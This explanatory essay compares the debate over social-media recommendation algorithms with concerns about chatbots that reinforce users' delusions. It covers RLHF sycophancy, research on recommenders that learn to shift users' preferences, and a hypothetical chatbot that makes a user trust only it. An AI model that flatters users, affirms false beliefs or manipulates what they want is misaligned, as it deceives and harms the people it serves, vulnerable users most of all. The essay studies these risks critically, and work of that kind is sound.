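# Recommendation algorithms, mental illness and conspiracy beliefs: what the debate over feeds teaches about AI chatbots

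## How feeds and chatbots choose what a person sees, and what a delusion is

A recommender system is software that picks and orders the posts or videos in each user's feed on platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, answers a user's messages with newly written text. From about 2017, critics said that feeds drew people, some of them mentally ill, into conspiracy theories and extremism. Since 2025, journalists, psychiatrists and the families of some users have made a similar accusation about chatbots that confirm a user's delusions. Judging either accusation requires some knowledge of how the software chooses what to show and what psychiatrists mean by a delusion.

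### How a feed ranks

Large platforms have too many items to evaluate each one in detail for every user. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by a working group of researchers and industry veterans, divides the selection process into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A quick, rough search then narrows the remainder, sometimes billions of items, to candidates that the user might plausibly want. Next, the platform ranks the candidates by giving each a score. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance to stop one subject from filling the screen. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016), by Google engineers, describes the two middle stages at YouTube, which used a separate neural network for each.

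Most of the argument about feeds concerns the score, which usually rests on predicted engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, minutes watched, replies or return visits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that companies use engagement because they can record a click or a skipped video at once. A company may care about next year's revenue or about keeping its users happy, but it has no good way to trace either back to one post in one feed.

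To make the prediction, the software looks at how similar users responded to similar posts. It judges similarity mostly by behaviour, so two people count as alike if they engaged with the same things. In YouTube's example, some tennis fans also enjoy jazz, so another tennis fan may get jazz videos without ever having watched one. The calculation doesn't consider whether a video is true unless the company adds a separate measure of quality. YouTube has one, which it trains on the judgements of human evaluators.

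A feed's ranking system commonly predicts how likely a user is to respond to a post in each of several ways, multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company sets, and adds the results. Facebook's 2018 formula, as Narayanan reconstructs it, combined the predicted chances of a like, a reaction, a reshare and a comment, then adjusted the total for the user's closeness to the poster. Changing the weights reorders everyone's feed, even when the posts stay the same.

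Changing what a recommendation system predicts can also change the order of its suggestions. Suppose video A has a 10% chance of a click, and people who click on it watch for 4 minutes on average. Video B has a 5% chance of a click, and people who click on it watch for 12 minutes. Ranking by clicks puts A first. Ranking by expected watch time, which is the chance of a click multiplied by the average viewing time, puts B first, because B scores 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 minutes and A scores 0.10 × 4 = 0.4 minutes.

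YouTube made this switch in 2012. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, the company compared its old reliance on clicks to recommending a television show because many people had flipped past it while channel surfing. YouTube admitted that year that ranking for views had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, and it joked about the cleavage in the thumbnails. Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube began ranking by watch time. The company later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and trained a model to predict the ratings of people who don't answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a live test on YouTube in which Google researchers ranked videos by predicted engagement over a period of days, whereas the existing system scored only the immediate response.

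These predictions are poor for any one person. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with less than 1% of recommended posts, and TikTok users with a little over 5%. He argues that the method is powerful across many users because it is good at matching niche material with the few people who may be receptive to it.

### How a chatbot writes

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. To produce a reply, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Each prediction uses the whole conversation so far, including the user's claims and, in many products, notes stored from earlier chats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes newer "reasoning systems" that generate intermediate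 steps before the final answer, which makes them better at mathematics, coding and science.

After this first training, a model continues text but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. That happens in a second phase, post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. The company first trains the model on good answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them, and an update makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. The rating combines several signals, including whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

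To train a chatbot on human approval, developers often show people two replies to the same message and ask which they prefer. From many such choices, a second model, called the reward model, learns to score each reply so that the difference between two scores predicts which reply people will choose. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%, and if reply 1 scores one point higher, it is 73%.

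Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how this kind of training (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) can affect sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth. In the idealised case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to one, where r is the reward and β measures how hard the company optimises for it. In an invented example, a model starts out agreeing with a false claim 30% of the time and correcting it 70% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing reply in 55% of comparisons. Training raises the rate of agreement to 34% at β = 1, 54% at β = 5 and 76% at β = 10, although the raters' slight preference is the same in each case. If raters favour correction, training lowers the rate of agreement instead. If the original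 model almost never endorses the false claim, there is very little agreement to amplify.

Raters do favour agreement, but only slightly on average. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, graded the replies in three collections of human choices. The preferred reply was more often the more agreeable one, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The collections differed sharply when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. In those cases, voters on Chatbot Arena, an open site for comparing models, preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators for Community Alignment, which recruits from five countries to study diverse values, preferred the less agreeable one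 by 2.3 points. A company's choice of raters, and of the question it asks them, may therefore matter as much as the training method.

A feed selects from what other people have made, while a chatbot composes new text for one person. Other people can watch a video in a feed, answer it or report it, and the platform can take it down. A chatbot's reply may appear only once, in a private conversation, and it can draw on the user's name, history and suspicions. A feed adapts to clicks and viewing time, whereas a chatbot adapts to what the user writes, usually with no change to the underlying model until the company's next update. The engineering of the two has begun to overlap. The feed code that X published in January 2026 uses a design ported from Grok-1, a language model, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. But X uses that design to predict engagement with posts, so the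 feed still selects from existing posts.

### Conspiracy belief, delusion and psychosis

A conspiracy belief is the belief, usually shared with others, that a secret group is behind events. A delusion is a false belief that a person holds firmly despite the evidence and that their culture does not share. It is often about the person themselves. In psychosis, a person loses contact with reality and has delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing things that are not there) or disordered thought. Psychosis occurs in schizophrenia, mania and severe depression, and some drugs can cause it.

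A woman who thinks that a drug company is hiding the harm its vaccine does has a conspiracy belief, and she can find plenty of people who agree with her. If she comes to think that the company has put microphones in her ceiling because she alone found out, a psychiatrist would start to consider whether she has a delusion.

Psychiatrists do not normally diagnose a belief that thousands of people share, however false it is. Someone who picks up such a belief from friends, a preacher or a video has acquired it the way people acquire most of what they know, by trusting others, so the mistake need not be a sign of mental disturbance. A delusion typically lacks this kind of support and persists even when everyone close to the person disputes it. The limit is also practical, because diagnosis is meant to identify people who need care. Counting every popular falsehood as a delusion would cover a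 large part of the population and make psychiatrists judge political and religious disputes.

Delusions and conspiracy beliefs are not always easy to separate. The themes of delusions (persecution, grandeur, control by an outside force) stay much the same from one period to another, while the details come from the world around the patient. American patients feared Germans during the Second World War and Communists during the Cold War; more recent patients fear hacked phones. The details can also come from a public conspiracy theory. *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) describes the case of a Seattle man who killed his brother because he believed his brother was a shape-shifting alien reptile. Stories about such reptiles circulate widely among conspiracy theorists, but the idea that his own brother was one is not part of those stories.

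"AI psychosis" is a press term for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis, and it covers people with a long history of mental illness as well as people with none. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which the user and the chatbot both express steadily more confidence in a false belief. To tell whether a product adds to the number of people with delusions, researchers need the base rate, which is how common the condition is in a population apart from any effect of the product. If three people in a thousand had psychosis in a given year, a service with 100 million ordinary users would have about 300,000 users with psychosis that year, even if it had caused none of the cases.

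### Echo chambers, rabbit holes and radicalisation pathways

For years, people used the terms of the debate over feeds loosely. An echo chamber is a closed set of sources that repeat one view and shut out rebuttal. One can form without any recommendations, as in a forum whose moderators expel dissenters. A filter bubble is a uniform set of agreeable material selected by an algorithm. A rabbit hole is a series of recommendations, or of chatbot replies, that stays on one subject and becomes narrower. The subject can be harmless, such as medieval siege engines. A radicalisation pathway is a series of recommendations that grows more extreme.

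The neurologist Steven Novella points out in *Echochambers and Rabbit Holes* (2026) that a rabbit hole need not lead to more extreme views. Yet the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube* defines rabbit holes as sequences that present more extreme content over time, which makes them the same as pathways. Annie Chen and colleagues objected in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2022) that earlier fears about rabbit holes rested on anecdotes and lacked a precise definition. The confusion matters because people can easily mistake evidence of one phenomenon for evidence of another. A viewer who gets ten flat-earth videos in a row is in a rabbit hole, but that alone does not show that the tenth video was more extreme than the first.

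Researchers can separate them with an audit study, in which people or automated accounts follow and record recommendations. In *Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Algorithmic Bias*, for example, Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026) checked whether YouTube's suggestions differed with a user's politics or viewing history (an echo chamber), whether they depended on the video then playing (a rabbit hole), and whether they became both narrower and more extreme (a pathway).

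Even if a system's recommendations lead to increasingly radical videos, that describes only what the system shows. Yesilada and Lewandowsky distinguish this exposure from viewers becoming more radical themselves. They also treat the Seattle case as an anecdote. A journalist found that the man's likes on YouTube had shifted from martial arts and fitness to conspiracy theories and then to white nationalist material. His likes show what he approved of, but not whether he found it through a recommendation, a search or a friend's link.

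### A short chronology

- 2016–2017: In the months after the US presidential election, evidence mounted that YouTube's suggestions could send viewers to extremist and hateful videos, according to Popular Science's *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*.
- 2018: The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in The New York Times that YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers. Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions".
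- 2019: YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules, and it included conspiracy theories in that group.
- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.
- April 2025: OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on the 25th, and began withdrawing it on the 28th because it had made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic.
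- Later in 2025: Newspapers reported on users whose delusions had grown during long conversations with chatbots, and the phrase "AI psychosis" spread. Several families sued chatbot makers, alleging that the products had contributed to a relative's death.
- June 2026: Brown and colleagues released their audit of YouTube, which drew on recommendations they had recorded in the autumn of 2020.

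## The view that the system leads people in

People who hold this view accept that viewers choose what to click, but argue that the software selects the options and can lead someone who came for ordinary material to beliefs they would never have looked for. Journalists and former employees based the case on what they saw on YouTube and in Facebook's internal files. AI safety researchers added a theoretical argument that a system trained on clicks can get more of them by changing the people who use it.

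### YouTube's critics

In 2016 Zeynep Tufekci was checking quotations in videos of Donald Trump's rallies when YouTube began to recommend and play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. Tufekci (2018) recounts in *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* that she then opened another account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders. Before long YouTube was recommending videos about secret government agencies and the American government's supposed part in the September 11 attacks. Harmless subjects escalated too, and she wrote that "it seems as if you are never 'hard core' enough." Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

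Google earns more from advertising the longer people watch, and Tufekci suspected that YouTube's system had picked up a general human attraction to material more extreme than whatever a person started with. She did not think that YouTube's engineers had intended this. She compared YouTube to a restaurant that keeps serving sugary, fatty food until its customers' tastes adjust and they ask for more, and whose managers then say they only serve what people want. Her test accounts showed that YouTube recommended more extreme videos, but they could not show whether those recommendations changed people's tastes.

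She also worried about who the recommendations would reach. In a 2017 radio interview, WAMC's *How YouTube Is Changing Our Viewing Habits*, she spoke of people who relied on the recommendation engine to bring "young, vulnerable, gullible people" to their message. In a later Scientific American column, *YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm Has a Dark Side*, she called the problem "deep and structural" because the business model rewards whatever people watch most. YouTube had just promised to recommend less borderline content, a change it estimated would affect fewer than 1% of videos.

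Tufekci admitted that good data was hard to get. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called her exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, helped with that investigation. Google fired him in 2013, citing his performance, but he says it was because he pushed too hard for changes.

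Chaslot wrote a program to collect the evidence that Tufekci lacked. According to The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018), the program searched for a term, picked a video from the results, and followed and recorded several layers of "up next" recommendations. Before the 2016 election, it was many times more likely to reach a pro-Trump video than a pro-Clinton one, whichever candidate it started with. Of the recommended videos about climate change, 70% called it a hoax, according to Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017), a university blog post on his early results. Chaslot had little hope that fact-checkers could keep up, telling EU DisinfoLab for *The many faces fighting disinformation*, "If the algorithm decides 70% of the views, it's a losing battle."

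The program ran with no viewing history, so it recorded what YouTube would recommend to a viewer it knew nothing about. That makes the climate result worse in one way, since this viewer had shown no interest in hoaxes. But it also means Chaslot could not show YouTube learning about a particular viewer and adjusting its recommendations in response.

Kevin Roose's *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (New York Times, 2019) describes Caleb Cain, a liberal college dropout from West Virginia who was broke and depressed when he went to YouTube for help. In late 2014 the site recommended a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who also campaigned against feminism. Cain went on to watch a circle of right-wing entertainers and, he said, "just kept falling deeper and deeper into this." In 2016 he watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than double the previous year's number, and far-right channels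 made up most of his media diet. After the election he began watching open white nationalists, although he said he never accepted Holocaust denial or the case for a white state.

Roose blamed a mix of Cain's alienation, persuasive broadcasters and YouTube's engineering. In 2012 YouTube began ranking videos by watch time, which suited far-right creators who already made long videos. Later, researchers at Google Brain, Google's AI division, noticed that the recommendations kept people in narrow niches until they got bored. They built a system called Reinforce, which used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time and broaden what people watched. WRAL TechWire's *Unraveling YouTube’s ‘rabbit hole’ recommendation algorithm* (2019) reports that Roose learned of Reinforce from a technical conference talk with fewer than a thousand views online, and that he called the find his "biggest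 breakthrough". In the talk, Google Brain researcher Minmin Chen said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state," and reported that Reinforce had raised views across the site by nearly 1%.

YouTube confirmed that it used reinforcement learning but said it did so to make recommendations more accurate, by offsetting a bias towards popular videos. Its officials denied that recommendations led people to extremes. They said that in internal tests, people who watched an extreme video were then recommended videos that were, on average, more moderate, but they declined to share the data.

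Cain gave Roose a log of more than 12,000 videos and 2,500 searches, which is far better evidence than most such stories have. But the log begins in 2015, so the account of the Molyneux recommendation that first drew him in appears to rest on Cain's memory. The log also can't show what he would have watched under a different ranking system. If the system led Cain in, it also seems to have helped lead him out. In 2018 it began to recommend left-wing creators who had copied the subjects and style of far-right videos, partly to reach the same audience, and they changed his mind.

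### Facebook's own research

Facebook's researchers had the company's records, whereas outsiders had to guess how YouTube worked. Some of these researchers reached conclusions as harsh as Tufekci's. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) reported on a 2016 presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. She had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret. Her presentation also contained what became the most quoted number in this debate: "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of those joins came through two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover".

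The number is strong evidence of how people reached these groups, since nearly two-thirds of those who joined did so through a suggestion by Facebook. The company can't claim that those people searched for the group by name. The number is weaker evidence that the suggestions caused them to join, because some would have found the group anyway, through a friend or a search. The share for other groups, such as gardening groups, would also be a useful comparison. If recommendations produced 64% of all joins on Facebook, then the tools were growing extremist groups in the same way as every other kind. That would still be a problem, but a different one from tools that favour extremist groups in particular.

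By 2018 other Facebook employees had warned executives in a slide that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness." A team called Common Ground proposed remedies, such as recommending a wider range of groups to users, and described some of its ideas as "antigrowth". Executives weakened or blocked much of this work. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, said he had been trying to bring discipline to the process, and a spokeswoman said the company had learned a lot since 2016.

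In 2019 a Facebook researcher tested the site from the user's side by inventing Carol Smith, a conservative mother from North Carolina who was interested in politics, parenting and Christianity and followed Fox News and Donald Trump. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, later quoted the study in a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Vice's *Facebook Knew It Was Fueling QAnon* reports that the recommended pages became polarising within one day and began to include conspiracy content within two. In "less than 1 week" Facebook recommended QAnon, the theory that Trump was secretly fighting a cabal of Satanist paedophiles. NBC News, in a report excerpted in Hack Liberty's *‘Carol’s Journey’*, said that Facebook recommended QAnon groups sooner, within two days. It added that Carol never joined them, but that within a week her feed was still full of groups and pages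 that broke Facebook's own rules.

Carol, an invented user, had shown no interest in conspiracy theories, yet Facebook quickly recommended conspiracy content to her unprompted. This counts against the view that feeds only reflect the interests people already have. Because Carol wasn't real, the study could not show how many people like her would have followed the recommendations or come to believe the theories.

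Users also led other people in. According to the documents in Vice, one QAnon supporter sent more than 377,000 group invitations in under five months. Facebook limited invitations to 100 a day before the 2020 election, then lifted the limit because it had slowed the growth of groups. A departing employee wrote that the company had known "for over a year" that its recommendations could quickly lead users to conspiracy groups.

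### Russell's argument

In all these accounts, the system promotes extreme material because people find it gripping. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed another reason in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A system designed to maximise clicks can do well by finding items the user already likes, but he argued that it can do better by changing the user's preferences "so that they become more predictable", because it can then supply items the user is almost sure to click. Russell thought people with extreme political views were more predictable in this sense. In the same passage, reproduced in Philosophies of Life's *Algorithms that change us*, he added that such algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent". They can work without any understanding of politics or minds, by trying things, counting clicks and doing more of what worked.

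A toy case makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose a feed shows one item at each of 100 steps, and a user with mixed tastes clicks on 50% of ordinary items. Ordinary items therefore bring 50 clicks. Now suppose the feed spends the first ten steps on extreme items. The user clicks on only 30% of these, but the experience turns them into someone who clicks on 80% of extreme items from then on. The total is

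10 × 0.3 + 90 × 0.8 = 3 + 72 = 75 clicks.

A ranker that looks only one step ahead always picks the ordinary item, because 50% is higher than 30%. It therefore never takes the ten poor steps that lead to the more profitable user. A long-horizon learner, meaning one trained to maximise the total, can discover that the later gains outweigh the losses from those steps. With these numbers, they do so in any run of 17 steps or more.

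The strategy does not have to work on most people. If the ten steps changed 8% of users and left the rest as they were, the average would be slightly above 50 clicks, and a system that could tell in advance which users would change would do much better. But if 35% of users got annoyed and left after the tenth step, the strategy would lose clicks overall even if it changed everyone who stayed. The argument therefore depends on facts about people, such as how easily they change and how soon they leave, as well as on how the software learns.

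### Induced preference shift

An induced preference shift is a change that a recommender causes in what its users want. Three groups of researchers have modeled Russell's idea with mathematics and simulations, and their results make the division between short-sighted and far-sighted systems less clear-cut.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that predicts clicks. It can become more accurate by improving its model of the audience or by changing the audience so that clicks are easier to predict. The audience can change because people develop new interests or because the less predictable ones leave. Most machine learning methods assume that predictions cause neither change. Engineers may hide the incentive to change the audience by training the system only on immediate results, and Krueger and colleagues asked whether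 it stays hidden.

They tested this with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting raises its current reward by half a point and lowers the next one by a full point. A learner trained only on the current reward should always defect, so if it keeps cooperating, something in the training has made future rewards affect its behavior. Simple short-sighted learners defected, as expected. Then the researchers added an outer loop, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the learners now cooperated, although nobody had changed the reward. Q-learning, a common method that normally takes later rewards into account, led to cooperation in three runs out of five without an outer loop, even though the researchers had set it to count only the current reward.

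In a simulated news service, adding the outer loop made the recommender accurate sooner, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift into the simulation, where seeing an article always increases a user's interest in its topic, so the finding is about how much the outer loop added. The worry is that a company could design a ranker to optimise only for immediate results and still get one that acts to improve later results. A company that runs several versions of its feed and keeps the one that retains the most users is also using an outer loop, though Krueger and colleagues did not test that case.

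Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal diagram of the problem. One path runs from a recommendation to a click and then to the reward, as the designers intend. Another runs from a recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks, and then to the reward. They call the use of this second path "user tampering". To define it, they compare the policy a system learned with the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting the fact that the user's preferences can change. The definition does not require the system to have intentions.

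Their simulation had five kinds of user, from strong left to strong right, and a recommender that chose among left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles for 30 steps. Borrowing from research on polarisation, they assumed that articles from the opposing side push people further towards their own. With a left-wing user, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the run estimating what the user liked. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which the user now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists did not polarise in this simulation, and the system showed them centrist articles.

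This is almost exactly the toy case, and the system learned it without instruction. But a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with whatever had worked best, got about as much engagement. Kasirzadeh and Evans found this alarming because training kept settling on the manipulative policy when a fairly harmless one would have worked about as well. It also means that tampering added little engagement, so a company might be able to give it up without losing much.

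*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) compares long-horizon and short-sighted recommenders on simulated users. These users drift towards preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy, and are more predictable under some preferences than others. The long-horizon system scored 7.49 for engagement and the short-sighted one 5.71. When the researchers scored the same choices by the preferences users had held at the start, the long-horizon system got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. Users of the long-horizon system were therefore happily choosing things that would have given them nothing under their original preferences.

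The short-sighted recommender pulled users towards the same spot, only less strongly, which qualifies the toy case. A one-step ranker has no reward for giving up clicks today to get a different user tomorrow. But if extreme items already get the most clicks today, it will show them, and the user may change as a side effect, as in Tufekci's restaurant. Making every feed short-sighted would therefore remove the reward for changing people, but feeds could still change them.

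Carroll and colleagues also tested a remedy. They estimated how users' preferences would have developed under random recommendations, and penalised the system when preferences departed from that course or from where they started. The penalised long-horizon system scored 6.21 when judged by users' original preferences. Engagement fell to 5.28, about 30% less than without the penalty, which may be more than a company would give up voluntarily.

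### Has it happened in a real feed?

Nobody in this literature has observed a deployed feed doing what the simulated ones do. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, the writer accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubts Russell's claim that existing ones do. The writer argues that changing a person is hard, and that any gain from it would be small compared with the noise in the data and the easier gain from guessing what the person already likes. The writer also distinguishes changing what people want from changing what they know about. Someone who discovers a new channel and watches all of it may have had the same tastes all along.

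The toy case supports part of this doubt. A learner that tries one extreme item at random gets only a loss, 30% against 50%. It has to try ten in a row with the same user and then connect a much later rise in clicks with those early losses, while the user's job, friends and mood are also changing. This is easier in the simulations than in real life. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a system would act on the incentive, and wrote that the extent of manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured". Kasirzadeh and Evans called their simulation "highly abstracted".

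Defenders of the argument reply that platforms already use the techniques it depends on. A respondent on the forum pointed to Facebook's experiments with reinforcement learning for notifications, and YouTube confirmed to Roose that it used the technique for recommendations. Chen's remark about leading users to "a different state" sounds like a description of the effect, but it may only mean that users take up new interests, as when a jazz fan starts watching cooking videos, since variety was one of the system's aims.

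Their better reply is that the companies hold the evidence. Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition requires comparing two trained policies, and Carroll and colleagues' method for estimating shifts needs long records of what users saw and chose. Outside auditors can follow YouTube's recommendations, but they can't retrain its recommender or see how the same people's tastes would develop under another one. The lack of proof therefore doesn't rule out Russell's mechanism, but the mechanism is still not established, and his remark that the consequences include "the resurgence of fascism" went far beyond anything he or his colleagues had measured. There is much better evidence for the simpler claim that Facebook and YouTube recommended extreme material to people who had not asked for it.

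### From clicks to approval

In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike pointed out that the incentive was not confined to recommendations, and warned that the same problem could arise "whenever human feedback is used in training". A system can get better ratings by giving better answers, or by changing people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. Training on human feedback looked like a promising way to tell a system what people really want, and Leike had already co-written a paper on it. The 2020 paper did not discuss chatbots, but companies now train chatbots on human feedback, so the warning applies to them too.

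For a chatbot, the user's approval takes the place of the click. If a man suspects that his colleagues are watching him, a chatbot that agrees may please him immediately, and training on such immediate approval can produce sycophancy without any long-term optimization. In the equivalent of the toy case, the chatbot would gradually make him trust only the chatbot, even if that required some unwelcome replies early on, because such a user returns every day and approves of nearly everything.

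Whether training could find that strategy depends on what the company rewards. When a paid rater compares two replies and moves on, training does not reward the system for changing the rater. That changes if the company trains on ratings from its own users over whole conversations, or chooses between versions of a model by how many people come back. Kasirzadeh and Evans identified two conditions that together make a feed dangerous: the system can learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones, and the company defines success as engagement. A chatbot trained on return visits would meet both conditions.

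## The view that people bring their beliefs with them

Russell's argument assumes that a feed can turn a person with mixed tastes into one who wants extreme material. Others doubt that this happens often. They think most viewers of extreme videos were already looking for such material, and most people with delusions about a chatbot were ill, or becoming ill, before they started using it. In their view, the technology mainly makes such beliefs visible, because a viewing history or a chat log now records what people used to keep to themselves.

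### Supply and demand on YouTube

*Right-Wing YouTube* (Munger and Phillips, 2022) treats extreme videos as a market with suppliers and customers. On the supply side, one person with a laptop camera can make an hour of video in an hour. Fans can pay the creator directly, through monthly pledges or paid messages read out during a live stream. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month from pledges before he closed his account. Someone with unpopular opinions can therefore make a living from a small, devoted audience without a job at a television network.

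A recommendation can put a video in front of people, but they will stop watching if it bores them. Munger and Phillips list reasons some people, especially young men, were receptive to the far right before they saw any of its videos, among them unemployment, isolation and a sense of having lost their place in the world. Suppose a man with white nationalist sympathies used to watch Fox News because nothing closer to his views was on. When white nationalists start making videos, he switches. His viewing has become more extreme without any change in his opinions.

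Munger and Phillips tested this against about 26,000 videos from 35 right-wing channels. They sorted the channels into conservatives, the alt-right (open white nationalists) and the "alt-lite", who liked to cause offence but mostly weren't openly white nationalist. Viewing of all three groups rose between 2013 and 2016. From the middle of 2017, the alt-right and alt-lite lost viewers steeply even though they were uploading more, while conservative channels grew or held steady. This decline began before YouTube started demoting far-right videos in January 2019. Munger and Phillips favour the explanation that many conservative viewers had watched the extreme channels for lack of anything closer to their views, and left when mainstream conservatives arrived.

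The fall is evidence against the idea that YouTube was converting more and more people, but it doesn't rule conversion out. A channel that converts 5,000 moderates a month but loses 10,000 existing viewers will still have a shrinking audience. Munger and Phillips say they are "merely proposing a hypothesis", and they allow that recommendations may still have played a large role. When they counted again in May 2020, old conservative videos had gained so many views that the original pattern was hard to see.

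Manoel Horta Ribeiro, whose team had followed people's comments from channel to channel, responded to an early draft in *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019). He pointed out that YouTube had banned the alt-right channels ranked first, third and fifth by views, which might account for some of the decline. His main objection was that supply and demand could not explain why many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented on milder channels. This migration looked to him like a movement drawing in newcomers.

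Migration fits both accounts, though. The man who watched Fox News for want of anything stronger would also have moved from milder channels to harsher ones. Telling him apart from a convert would require knowing what he believed before he started watching, which comments don't show. Horta Ribeiro conceded that his paper had not shown that the algorithm had a noteworthy effect on the alt-right's audience. He had only a couple of months of recommendations from 2019, none of them personalised.

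Munger's later work treats audience demand as less fixed. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger (2024) argues that audience measurement is central, since creators learn what their audience wants from likes, views and comments. Munger describes radicalisation as "accelerated feedback between audiences and creators, radicalizing each other." On this account, viewers still arrive with opinions, but those opinions may change. In SSRC's *Social Data Research Fellowship*, Munger reasons that if committed ideologues supply most extremist videos, YouTube should demote or ban them, but if people out for profit supply them, it should cut off the advertising money.

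### The moral-panic argument

In a draft quoted in Slashdot's *Maybe It's Not YouTube's Algorithm That Radicalizes People*, Munger and Phillips also suggested that blaming the algorithm became popular because it implied an obvious solution, one "flattering to the journalists and academics studying the phenomenon."

The economics writer Noah Smith went further in Noahpinion's *The YouTube Nazi Panic was just another moral panic*. A moral panic is a rapid rise in public alarm about a group or thing seen as a threat to people's values. Smith's main precedent is the 1980s alarm about Dungeons & Dragons, a tabletop role-playing game that some Christian groups called satanic. One campaigner, Patricia Pulling, blamed the game for her teenage son's suicide. Later, relatives of young men who had joined the far right accused YouTube of brainwashing them. Smith objects that relatives cannot know what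 would have happened otherwise, because a son who watched right-wing videos may already have been considering right-wing ideas.

He therefore asked for evidence of three things: that YouTube's algorithm leads people to extremist videos, that many of those people had no prior interest in such videos, and that watching them makes people more extreme. This is a fair standard. Most accusations against YouTube offer evidence of only the first. Facebook's test with the invented user Carol Smith offers evidence of the first two, though on a different platform, but not of the third.

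Smith thought that studies of real viewers had nearly settled the question in YouTube's favour, although the best data came from after the 2019 change to its recommendations. He doubted that the site had radicalised people before then, because two studies with earlier data had found no sign of it. But one was Munger and Phillips's count of views, which can't distinguish converts from people who were already sympathetic. The other used recommendations from channel pages, which differ from those a logged-in viewer sees while watching videos. Smith also mentioned that a friend watched alt-right videos on his account in 2018 and that no far-right recommendations followed, but this anecdote is no better than the ones he objected to.

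Calling something a moral panic may explain why people believed a claim on thin evidence. Whether the claim is true is a separate matter.

### Orben's cycle

In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben tries to explain why these alarms recur. She begins with Mary Preston, an American paediatrician who studied hundreds of children in 1941 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in the cinema. Preston compared them to alcoholics. Americans owned 1.5 million radios in 1923 and 44 million by 1940.

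Orben divides the cycle into four stages. A technology spreads, and people connect it with some change in society that already worries them. Politicians take up the issue, since standing up for children wins them attention, and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from nothing, because no theory carries over from the last technology. Their results arrive too late to guide policy, and by then a newer technology has usually appeared. The public forgets the old one, and the cycle begins again.

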